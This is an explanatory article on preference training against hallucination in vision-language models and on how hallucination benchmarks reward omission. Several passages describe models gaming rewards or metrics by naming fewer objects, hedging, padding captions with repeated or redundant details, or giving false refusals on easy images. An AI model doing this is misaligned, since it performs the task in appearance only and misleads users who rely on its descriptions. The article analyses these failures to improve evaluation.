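# Faithfulness, Detail and Helpfulness in Preference Training Against Visual Hallucination

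## Preference training against visual hallucination

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents, draft radiology reports and describe surroundings to blind users. The models also *hallucinate*, meaning they make statements about the image that it does not support, such as naming an absent object, giving a wrong colour or count, or describing a relation between two people that the picture does not show. A common remedy is preference training, in which developers compare better and worse responses to the same image and adjust the model to make the better ones more probable. Hallucination rates generally fall after such training, but the reason is less clear, because a model that writes less, or more vaguely, also makes fewer false statements.

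### Where the invented objects come from

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *HII-DPO*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into numerical vectors. The projector converts those vectors into the form in which the decoder receives words. The decoder is a large language model that writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

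The decoder's dependence on preceding words causes much of the hallucination. It has learned from text which words tend to occur together, so "sink" is a likely word soon after "kitchen" whether or not the picture contains one. Researchers call this a language prior or language bias. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, gave an example with a picture of a knife and a plate. When they added noise to the image and had the model complete a sentence that began by mentioning the knife, "fork" became more probable than "plate".

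Yang and colleagues tested the same tendency by masking an object in a photograph until an object detector no longer found it, then asking several models for a detailed description. They kept about 800 images on which every screening model named the missing object in at least five of ten attempts. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, named the absent object in 68.6% of its descriptions of these images. Asked directly whether the object was visible, it answered yes 52.2% of the time. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers selected difficult images and LLaVA-1.5 was one of the screening models. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number, because the absent objects that were named fit their scenes, such as sinks in bathrooms, boats at waterfronts and trains on railway lines.

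Newer models have the problem too. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, wrote 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are real but unusual. Each model answered first without the image and then with it. When its first answer was wrong, GPT-5.5 kept it 26.0% of the time after receiving the image, Gemini 3 Flash 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30.4%. Ma and colleagues correctly conclude that larger models do not solve the problem, but their averages show that size helps. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, this rate falls from 63.2% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 72 billion.

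A model can also register the right evidence and still write the wrong word. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill the blank in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the picture the women play soccer and some men play volleyball, yet a model may answer "volleyball". Fang and colleagues examined cases where Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, gave the same wrong answer with and without the image. In 92.9% of these cases, it correctly confirmed that the right thing (here, soccer) was in the picture. It passed the questions about misleading alternatives, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, in only 16.1%. The correct answer was always "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce part of this gap. Still, if the evidence is often present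 inside the model, training that only changes which words it prefers could make its descriptions more accurate, though it could also just make the model stop mentioning certain objects, such as sinks.

### Chosen and rejected responses

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same image and prompt, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. Zhou and colleagues used existing image descriptions as the chosen responses and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, insert plausible errors to make the rejected ones. One chosen caption describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rejected version adds fishing poles, which are not in the picture. Yang and colleagues instead had the model being trained write both responses and used an object detector to check the objects mentioned. The responses in each pair share the same opening, followed by a sentence that is accurate in one and names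 an absent object in the other.

The usual way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Before DPO, developers first trained a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward minus a penalty. The penalty was a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

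Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem. The optimal model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. In a comparison of two responses that term cancels. Developers therefore need no separate reward model, because the probabilities of the model in training already define a reward. With an image added to the input, this implicit reward for a response y is

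$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,x)}$$

and the loss compares the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, v the image, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟, the dataset of pairs. π_θ(y | v, x) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, assigns to the response y, which is the product of its token probabilities. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one response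 depends on the difference between the two rewards.

At the first step the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log(½), about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen caption and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.2, the value Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used in *DA-DPO*, the expression inside σ becomes 0.277 and the loss falls to about 0.564. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, it would fall by the same amount if the chosen caption's probability stayed the same and the rejected caption's dropped to a quarter of its former value.

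Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Updates are largest for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order, and they shrink as the reward gap in favor of the chosen response grows. With a large β, a small departure from the reference model already produces a wide gap, so the updates shrink early and the model stays close to the reference. A small β lets it move further away. According to Qiu and colleagues, a larger β preserves general ability, while a smaller one gives more weight to the preferences and risks overfitting.

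The loss has no term for whether an individual claim is true, so the model learns whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses in the data. In the boat example, that is mostly the fishing poles, but in another dataset it could be length or caution.

### Scoring the model's own responses

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning trains on responses that the current model has just written. One widely used form is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. In captioning, the model writes several captions of one image (eight in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026)), and a judge model or a formula gives each a reward. To calculate each caption's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the caption's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four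 captions earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes captions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, while a KL penalty again keeps the model close to a reference. In the basic version, every token of a caption receives the same advantage, so the true words in a poor caption lose probability along with the false ones. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the reward. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), which applies GRPO to detailed captions, adds several reward terms together, including one for coverage and one for length.

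### Four ways to lower a hallucination rate

In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a kitchen shows eight objects that a careful viewer would name: a table, a kettle, mugs, a loaf of bread, a chair, a window, a stove and a shelf. A model's caption names six objects, but two of them, a sink and a refrigerator, are not in the photograph. The caption's *coverage*, the share of the objects present that it mentions, is four out of eight. The table shows this caption and four changes to it.

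| Change | Caption | False objects among those named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A kettle, two mugs and a loaf of bread sit on a wooden table. Behind it are a sink and a refrigerator. | 2 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Correction | A kettle, two mugs and a loaf of bread sit on a wooden table. Behind it are a stove and a shelf. | 0 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Deletion, true objects included | A kettle sits on a wooden table. | 0 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
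| Vague wording | A kettle, two mugs and a loaf of bread sit on a wooden table. Behind it are some fixtures and possibly an appliance. | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Refusal | I cannot describe this image reliably. | none named | 0 of 8 |

"Hallucination rate" can mean the share of mentioned objects or claims that are false, or the share of responses that contain at least one false statement. All four changes score perfectly on the second measure, but only the correction requires the model to recognise the stove and the shelf. The short caption avoids errors by leaving out facts. The vague one hedges where the image would support a definite claim, and the refusal is a false abstention, since the image is easy to describe. The table leaves out a milder case, in which a model could drop the sink and the refrigerator and keep everything else. That would be a real but modest improvement, since the reader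 would lose no true information.

A real caption can show several of these changes at once. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) prints a caption of a skier from InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, before and after training. The earlier caption falsely mentions a snowboarder, a group of spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift. The later one leaves these out and adds the skier's poles, but it also drops the orange flags on the slope, which Nguyen and colleagues had not marked as false.

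The question is which of these changes preference training produces, and in what proportion. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a reward that mainly counts false objects by naming fewer objects. *ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes repeated use of phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B", because a captioning model can use them to avoid explicit errors. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, since nothing in the text points to them. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI judges on flawed responses to blind and low-vision users, and even the most accurate, GPT-5.4, was weak at identifying omitted evidence.

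Whether a false claim or an omission does more harm depends on the task. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an application built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for two weeks. The application answered 22.2% of their requests incorrectly and abstained on 10.8%. Some of the errors involved medication doses, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Here a false claim is worse than none, because a fluent wrong number gives the user no reason to check, whereas someone told that the label is unreadable can ask another person. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that blind users caught only about half of the errors in object detection. In radiology, an omission can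 be worse. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadMatch* that a report that leaves out a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, may misdirect the patient's care. They also scored a fixed "normal" report that used the same text for every patient. Across 5,125 abdominal CT studies, it made no unsupported significant claims but missed an average of 5.34 significant findings per study.

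## What object-based hallucination scores count

Most tests of visual hallucination compare the objects a model names with a list of the objects in the photograph. This comparison can reveal both objects the model invented and objects it left out, but the most widely reported scores count only the invented ones.

### CHAIR and Object HalBench

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the score on which most later work builds, Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance (CHAIR). It has an object-level and a caption-level version:

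$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A program first uses a list of synonyms to match words in each caption to 80 object classes. "Player" becomes "person", and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The classes come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined the objects. A mention counts as true if its class appears among the outlined objects or in one of the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is false, so CHAIR_i is 33%.

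Neither version penalizes omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that nobody expects captions to list everything because they are summaries, and citing earlier research in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. That was reasonable for the one-sentence captions of 2018, but researchers now usually ask for detailed descriptions, where a missing object matters more. CHAIR_s even improves when a model names no objects, because an empty caption counts as error-free.

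Object HalBench is a variant of CHAIR often used in work on preference training. *RLHF-V* (2023) applied it to 300 COCO photographs with eight different requests for a detailed description, and used ChatGPT to extract the objects named in each response. Its mention-level rate matches CHAIR_i. Its response-level rate differs slightly from CHAIR_s because it excludes responses that name no COCO object, such as refusals. Like CHAIR, Object HalBench doesn't penalize omissions, so a response that names one object correctly and stops counts as a success.

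Researchers still use Object HalBench, as in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), but the procedure varies. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses the same name for a test with 500 photographs, a single prompt and exact word matching. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they have the same label.

### AMBER's four scores

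Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a benchmark that does measure omissions. Annotators labelled the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background items such as carpets and floors. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine in each scene. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image.", and a program extracts the nouns from its response and keeps those in AMBER's vocabulary. If R is the set of objects that remain, A the set of objects labelled as present and H the set of likely but absent ones, the four scores for one response are

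$$\text{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|}\qquad\text{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{Hal}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if CHAIR}>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{Cog}=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|R|}$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of objects in". CHAIR is the share of named objects that are false, Hal records whether the response contains any false object, and Cog is the share of named objects that are on the list of likely inventions. Only Cover, or coverage, falls when the model leaves something out.

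Cover is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues' summary figure, the AMBER Score, averages 1 − CHAIR with a score from yes/no questions, so leaving objects out of a description does not lower it. *PruneHal* (2025) reports CHAIR, Hal and Cog but not Cover, on the ground that only those three measure hallucination. Without Cover, a reader can't tell whether the model became more accurate or just briefer.

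AMBER's CHAIR is also calculated differently from CHAIR_i on COCO. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER averages the scores of individual responses, whereas the COCO version pools all mentions first. An error in a short response therefore counts for more in AMBER. Suppose one response names two objects and another names ten, and each contains one false object. Pooling gives 2 out of 12, or 16.7%, while averaging 50% and 10% gives 30%.

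### Tests that use questions

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) took a different approach with MMHal-Bench, introduced in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. GPT-4 rates answers to 96 open-ended questions about images from 0 to 6 for informativeness and hallucination. An answer with a false statement gets at most 2. An answer without one gets 3 if it is uninformative and more if it is useful. Papers usually report the average rating and a hallucination rate, which *Aligning with Your Own Voice* defines as the share of answers rated below 3. An omission can therefore lower the average rating, but it doesn't change the hallucination rate. With only 96 questions, a single answer moves that rate by about one percentage point. *HALMES* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

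Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced descriptions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. For the absent objects, the test's three versions use random objects, the most common objects in the dataset, or the objects that most often appear with those in the photograph. The last version is usually the hardest, because the language prior favours a wrong "yes".

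The main POPE score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "yes". Denying a present object therefore lowers the score. A model that correctly confirms a chair when asked is not penalised for leaving the chair out of a caption.

A model that always answers "yes" also gets a high F1. Half the correct answers are "yes", so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 66.7. MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, got exactly this result on two of the three versions. This baseline weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE, that it is more stable than CHAIR when the wording of the prompt changes. Across different wordings, LLaVA's CHAIR_i varied between 10.5% and 18.8%, while its POPE score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But with the standard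 wording, LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions, so its score could hardly have moved.

### Combining precision and coverage

Suppose an image has ten labelled objects. The base model names eight, six of them correctly. After different kinds of training, variant A names four objects and variant B names eight, and neither makes an error.

| Model | Objects named | Correct | CHAIR | Any false object? | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
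|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 6 | 25% | yes | 60% | 66.7 |
| Variant A | 4 | 4 | 0% | no | 40% | 57.1 |
| Variant B | 8 | 8 | 0% | no | 80% | 88.9 |

Both hallucination scores are perfect for both variants, although variant A recognizes or describes much less. Coverage distinguishes the variants, but it is no better than a hallucination score as the only target. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) points out that a model can get a hallucination rate of zero by outputting nothing and a recall of 100% by listing everything.

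The last column combines the two. Precision P is 1 − CHAIR, C is coverage, and their harmonic mean is

$$F_1=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so it is high only when both are high. Variant A scores below the base model on it, and variant B scores well above. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports it for COCO captions, and *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main score for captions.

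The equal weighting of precision and coverage is a choice, and the ranking can depend on it. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses a more general formula,

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PC}{\beta^2P+C}$$

in which a β below 1 gives more weight to precision and a β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. With β = 0.5, variant A scores 76.9 and the base model 71.4, so variant A now counts as an improvement. That could be the right verdict for medicine labels and the wrong one for radiology reports.

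A combined score also hides which of the two numbers changed. A model with 90% precision and 60% coverage scores 72, and so does a model with 60% precision and 90% coverage.

Guessing can also raise the harmonic mean. If an image has M labelled objects and the model names N different objects, T of them correctly, the harmonic mean is 2T/(N + M). Naming one more object raises this value on average whenever the chance of being right is greater than half the current score. For the base model in the example, which scores 0.667, that threshold is one in three. If the model adds four guesses and two are right, its score rises from 0.667 to 0.727, while the number of false objects doubles from two to four.

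A model can also pad a caption by repeating objects. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* defines CHAIR_i to count every mention of an object, but recall to count each class of object once. If the base model mentioned each of its six correct objects twice, its CHAIR_i would drop from 25% to 14% without any new information. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* offers a stricter version of recall, which counts only objects from answers without any hallucination. In its experiment, LLaVA had an ordinary recall of 21% and a strict recall of 7% when asked which objects were in a picture.

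### Why caption-level rates depend on length

Caption-level rates such as CHAIR_s and Hal have a further problem. If each mention has an independent probability p of being false, the probability that a caption with n mentions contains at least one false object is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each object mention independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with five mentions has a 23% chance of containing an error, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance. Training that cut mentions from ten to five without improving per-mention accuracy would therefore reduce the share of captions with an error by more than two fifths.

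Wang and colleagues' results include a real example of this. GPT-4V had a CHAIR of 4.6%, against 5.5% for Qwen-VL, a 2023 model from Alibaba, so a smaller share of the objects GPT-4V named was false. Yet 30.7% of GPT-4V's responses contained a false object, against 23.6% of Qwen-VL's, probably because GPT-4V said more. It covered 67.1% of the labelled objects, while Qwen-VL covered 49.4%. A ranking by Hal alone would put GPT-4V second, although it was the more accurate and more informative model.

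Real errors are not independent, which makes the caption-level rate even harder to interpret. *THRONE* (2024) notes that CHAIR_s records only whether a caption contains a hallucination, not how many. Errors that cluster in a few captions therefore produce a lower rate than the same number spread evenly. *RLHF-V* found that hallucinations were more clustered in GPT-4V's responses than in those of its own model. The worst 45.6% of GPT-4V's flawed responses contained three quarters of its hallucinations, while the RLHF-V model reached that share with 64.6% of its flawed responses.

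In practice, CHAIR_i depends on caption length, which it would not if p were the same for every mention. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) had the same LLaVA model describe 500 COCO photographs twice, once with a limit of 512 tokens and once with a limit of 64. The shorter limit reduced CHAIR_s from 46.2% to 21.0%, as expected, but it also reduced CHAIR_i from 12.9% to 6.2%. Coverage fell from 80.3% to 66.3%. The share of false mentions halved without any training because the later parts of the long captions contained proportionally more errors. The harmonic mean, calculated from these figures, fell from 83.6 to 77.7, which correctly reflects that the shorter captions were not better overall.

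### Moving along the curve or shifting it

The two token limits give two points on a curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. A tight length limit puts the model on the left, with few objects and few errors, and a request for more detail moves it to the right, where it names more objects and makes more mistakes. The curve normally slopes downwards because a model that names fewer objects can keep to those that are easiest to recognise.

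The hallucination rate can fall because the model has moved *along* this curve, becoming more selective about what it mentions but no better at telling which objects are present. Training can also *shift* the curve, so that the model makes fewer errors at the same level of detail.

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, measured such a curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining it. The model wrote 30 candidates for each next sentence, and a program kept the one with the best score. The score was a weighted sum of one reward for avoiding false objects, with weight w, and another for coverage, with weight 1 − w. These are the results on COCO:

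| Method | CHAIR_i | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| Selection, w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| Selection, w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| Selection, w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| Selection, w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

Changing w moves the system along a curve, from cautious captions to captions that mention many objects that are in the image and many that are not. Compared with ordinary generation, w = 0.25 gives almost the same coverage with half the share of false mentions, so selecting among candidates shifted the curve itself. This improvement requires more computation, and Mañas and colleagues found that more candidates shifted the curve further.

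This comparison at equal coverage is also the decisive control for preference training. Suppose someone trained Xing and colleagues' LLaVA model and reported a CHAIR_i of 7% at 66% coverage. This would look like a large improvement on the original 12.9%, but the untrained model already reached 6.2% at that coverage with a shorter token limit, so the training would have achieved less than shortening the limit. If the trained model reached 3% at the same coverage, the training would have reduced hallucination by more than shorter captions can.

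Many tables show only one point for the base model and one for the trained model. If precision rose and coverage didn't fall, the precision-coverage curve has shifted, because coverage falls as precision rises along a single curve. If precision rose and coverage fell, the trained model could be on the old curve, above it or below it, and the table doesn't show which.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, applied a similar test to six methods that reduce hallucination during generation, without retraining. They used three older models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-NeXT, methods with lower caption-level hallucination rates also tended to have lower coverage, with correlations of 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. No method was clearly better than the base model on both measures, but two methods designed to strengthen the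 link between words and image, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on COCO while preserving coverage. These two count as shifts by the equal-coverage standard, so requiring improvement on both measures, as Fazli and colleagues do, is stricter than necessary. The correlations are rough because they cover so few methods, and the study did not include preference training.

Other comparisons of generation methods also show that the trade-off between precision and coverage is common but avoidable. In *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) and *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), most of the competing methods gained precision and lost coverage, while the method each paper proposed avoided the loss.

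### Objects that the labels miss

Every score in this section depends on a list of objects, and COCO's list has only 80 classes. It has no class for a kettle, a shelf or a window, so mentioning one affects neither coverage nor CHAIR, whether or not it is in the image. The classes are also broad. Because "player" is counted as "person", a caption that calls a spectator a player is not penalized. A model could improve its CHAIR score by replacing "refrigerator" with "appliance", because the vaguer word is not on the list.

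The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes OpenCHAIR, which removes the fixed vocabulary. OpenCHAIR uses generated images of many more kinds of object and has a language model judge whether each named object fits the image's caption. Its result is still a hallucination rate, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Object scores also miss wrong colours, counts and relations, which is why FaithScore and similar measures count individual claims.

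Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call both "table". Partly for this reason, they added objects mentioned in the human captions to the list of true objects. They found that using only the labels or only the captions produced hallucination rates that were too high.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked POPE's labels by having two people re-examine all 500 photographs. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% were labeled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" questions, 1.7% were labeled wrongly, often because annotators had missed something small, such as a person behind glass, and another 4.3% were ambiguous. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place among 17 models, and many of the models answered more than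 90% of each kind of question correctly. A difference of one or two points on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence that one recent model identifies objects more accurately than another.

For captions, the choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of training method. Long and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, with COCO's labels and then with their own denser DOPA labels. With the denser labels, its measured object-level hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 11.8% and its coverage from 64.3% to 50.5%. Sparse labels make detailed captions look less accurate than they are, because a model that describes small background objects is more likely to name something real that nobody labelled than a model that mentions only the main subject.

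## Measuring missing facts and vague wording

Claim-level measures split a description into short statements and have a model check each one against the image, so they aren't tied to a list of objects. For instance, "Two red mugs stand on a table" contains five claims: there are mugs, there is a table, the mugs number two, they are red, and they stand on the table. If the mugs are blue, one of the five claims is false.

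### Faithfulness per claim

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, proposed an early measure of this kind. ChatGPT first separates the parts of a response that describe the image from those that offer analysis or general knowledge. It then breaks the descriptive parts into *atomic facts* about objects, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. A vision-language model, the verifier, decides whether the image supports each fact. FaithScore is the share of facts that pass:

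$$\text{FaithScore}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(e_j,I)$$

Here n is the fact count, the number of atomic facts in the response. I is the image, e_j is one of the facts, and s is 1 if the verifier finds the fact supported and 0 if not. On responses from two 2023 models, the score correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of faithfulness, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR.

FaithScore measures only precision. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't penalise a model for stating fewer facts, and they recommend reporting average response length alongside the score. The number of facts is more informative than the number of words, because a long description can contain few facts. Suppose a base model states 20 facts per image and 16 are true, for a FaithScore of 80%. One trained version states 8 facts, all true, and another states 20, of which 19 are true. The first scores higher, at 100% against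 95%, but it states half as many true facts as the base model, while the second states three more.

Their results also suggest how much a model could raise its FaithScore by saying less. InstructBLIP scored 0.895 for answers that named one object and 0.662 for answers that named ten. Some of this difference may come from the images, since crowded scenes lead to longer answers and are harder to describe.

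A high fact count can also be misleading if the facts are trivial. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as correct only if it is true and describes something a person could point to, which excludes general commentary. An empty description has no facts, so its precision is undefined. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero so that a model gets no reward for an empty description.

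The result also depends on the verifier. Jing and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5, which agreed with human labels on 85% of facts, more than any of the six alternatives they tried. They then used it to score six models, including LLaVA-1.5 itself, which ranked first. That ranking is weak evidence, because a model that mentions an absent refrigerator in a description may also confirm that it is there when asked. In the test by Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B often confirmed absent objects.

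### Correctness and completeness

A judge can check a claim using only the image, but to find an omission it also needs to know what the description should have contained. *VCap* (2026) defines a complete caption as one that covers as many of the image's describable facts as possible, but notes that nobody can list them all. Benchmarks therefore use a substitute for the full list, such as a very detailed human caption or a sample of facts.

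Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, took the first approach with DeCapBench, a set of 400 images with detailed human-checked captions. Their measure, DCScore, splits both the model's caption and the human one into small units of information. GPT-4o checks the model's units against the image, and a language model looks for matches between the two captions. If P is the set of units in the model's caption, T the true ones among them, O the units in the human caption and Q the matches, then

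$$\text{precision}=\frac{|T|}{|P|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|Q|+|T\setminus Q|}{|O|+|T\setminus Q|}$$

T∖Q contains the true details that the human caption lacks. Adding them to both the numerator and denominator of recall gives the model credit for these details. For example, if a model's caption has 10 units, of which 9 are true, and 6 of those match units in a 20-unit human caption, its precision is 90% and its recall is (6 + 3)/(20 + 3), or 39%. DCScore combines precision and recall with a harmonic mean.

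Across 500 captions, DCScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.19 for FaithScore. This suggests that people value completeness as well as accuracy, although the gap may also arise because GPT-4o is a better verifier. However, Gao and colleagues found that a video captioner can exploit a similar credit for extra details by adding true but redundant ones, so they capped the credit.

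Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, sampled facts instead. Their benchmark, CAPability, has nearly 11,000 images and videos and covers twelve kinds of information, including colour, number, spatial relations and written text. Each image or video serves to test one kind of information, usually through a single annotated fact, such as the number of one kind of object. GPT-4 Turbo then judges whether the caption gives that fact correctly, gives it wrongly or misses it. Precision is the share of correct answers among the captions that address the fact, and the *hit rate* is the share of captions that address it at all. Recall is the share of all captions that get it right, which equals precision times hit rate. These are the results for counting objects in images:

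| Model | Precision | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.6% | 39.0% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.4% | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 44.5% | 30.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate when it gave a number, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right number more often because it gave a number more often. The prompt explicitly asked for the number of each object, so an unclear request doesn't explain the omissions. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

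Liu and colleagues also asked the models direct questions about the same facts. GPT-4o answered 72.5% of the open-ended colour questions correctly, but in 26.6% of those cases its caption had left the colour out or got it wrong. So the model can often recognise a fact that its caption leaves out.

### How reliably judges find omissions

*ClaimDiff-RL* includes a test that counts false claims and missing facts separately. It uses 160 images from public benchmarks, each with a caption written by a person. The model under test writes a description of 200 to 300 words, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, compares it with the human caption. Gemini lists contradictions, extra information and missing facts, then checks the contradictions and extra information against the image. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so true additions and claims that can't be verified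 from the image don't count.

The paper reports the average numbers of hallucinations and missing facts per image. It deliberately doesn't divide them by caption length, so a model can halve its hallucinations by writing half as much, but its missing facts should then rise. The judge doesn't check omissions against the image, so it can count a mistake or a trivial remark in the human caption as a missing fact. The count also leaves out facts that neither caption mentions.

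Three human experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. The figure combines hallucinations and missing facts, so it doesn't show whether Gemini judges one better than the other. Because the experts reviewed only errors that Gemini had reported, the 87% also doesn't measure how many it overlooked.

Two other checks do separate the two kinds of error. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the same 480 descriptions as Gemini. The researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both judges put the descriptions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the second, Gemini judged one model's descriptions with and without the human captions.

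| Check | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between judges, with human caption | 0.537 | 0.334 |
| Rank correlation between judges, without it | 0.377 | 0.284 |
| Errors found per image, with human caption | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Errors found per image, without it | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The judges agreed less about omissions than about false claims. Low counts may explain part of this, since many descriptions tie when the average is below one missing fact per image, and a single disagreement can then change their order considerably. Without the human caption, Gemini found 45% fewer missing facts and 36% fewer hallucinations in the same descriptions. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the judge no longer having a caption to draw its attention to particular details. But the instructions also changed. The judge now had to list the important facts itself and ignore minor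 background details, so some of the omissions it no longer reported may have been excluded as minor.

People also agree less about omissions than about mistakes. In *PoSh* (2025), student annotators compared detailed image descriptions for both. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.509 for mistakes and 0.409 for omissions. For expert annotators, the correlations were 0.727 for mistakes and 0.501 for omissions.

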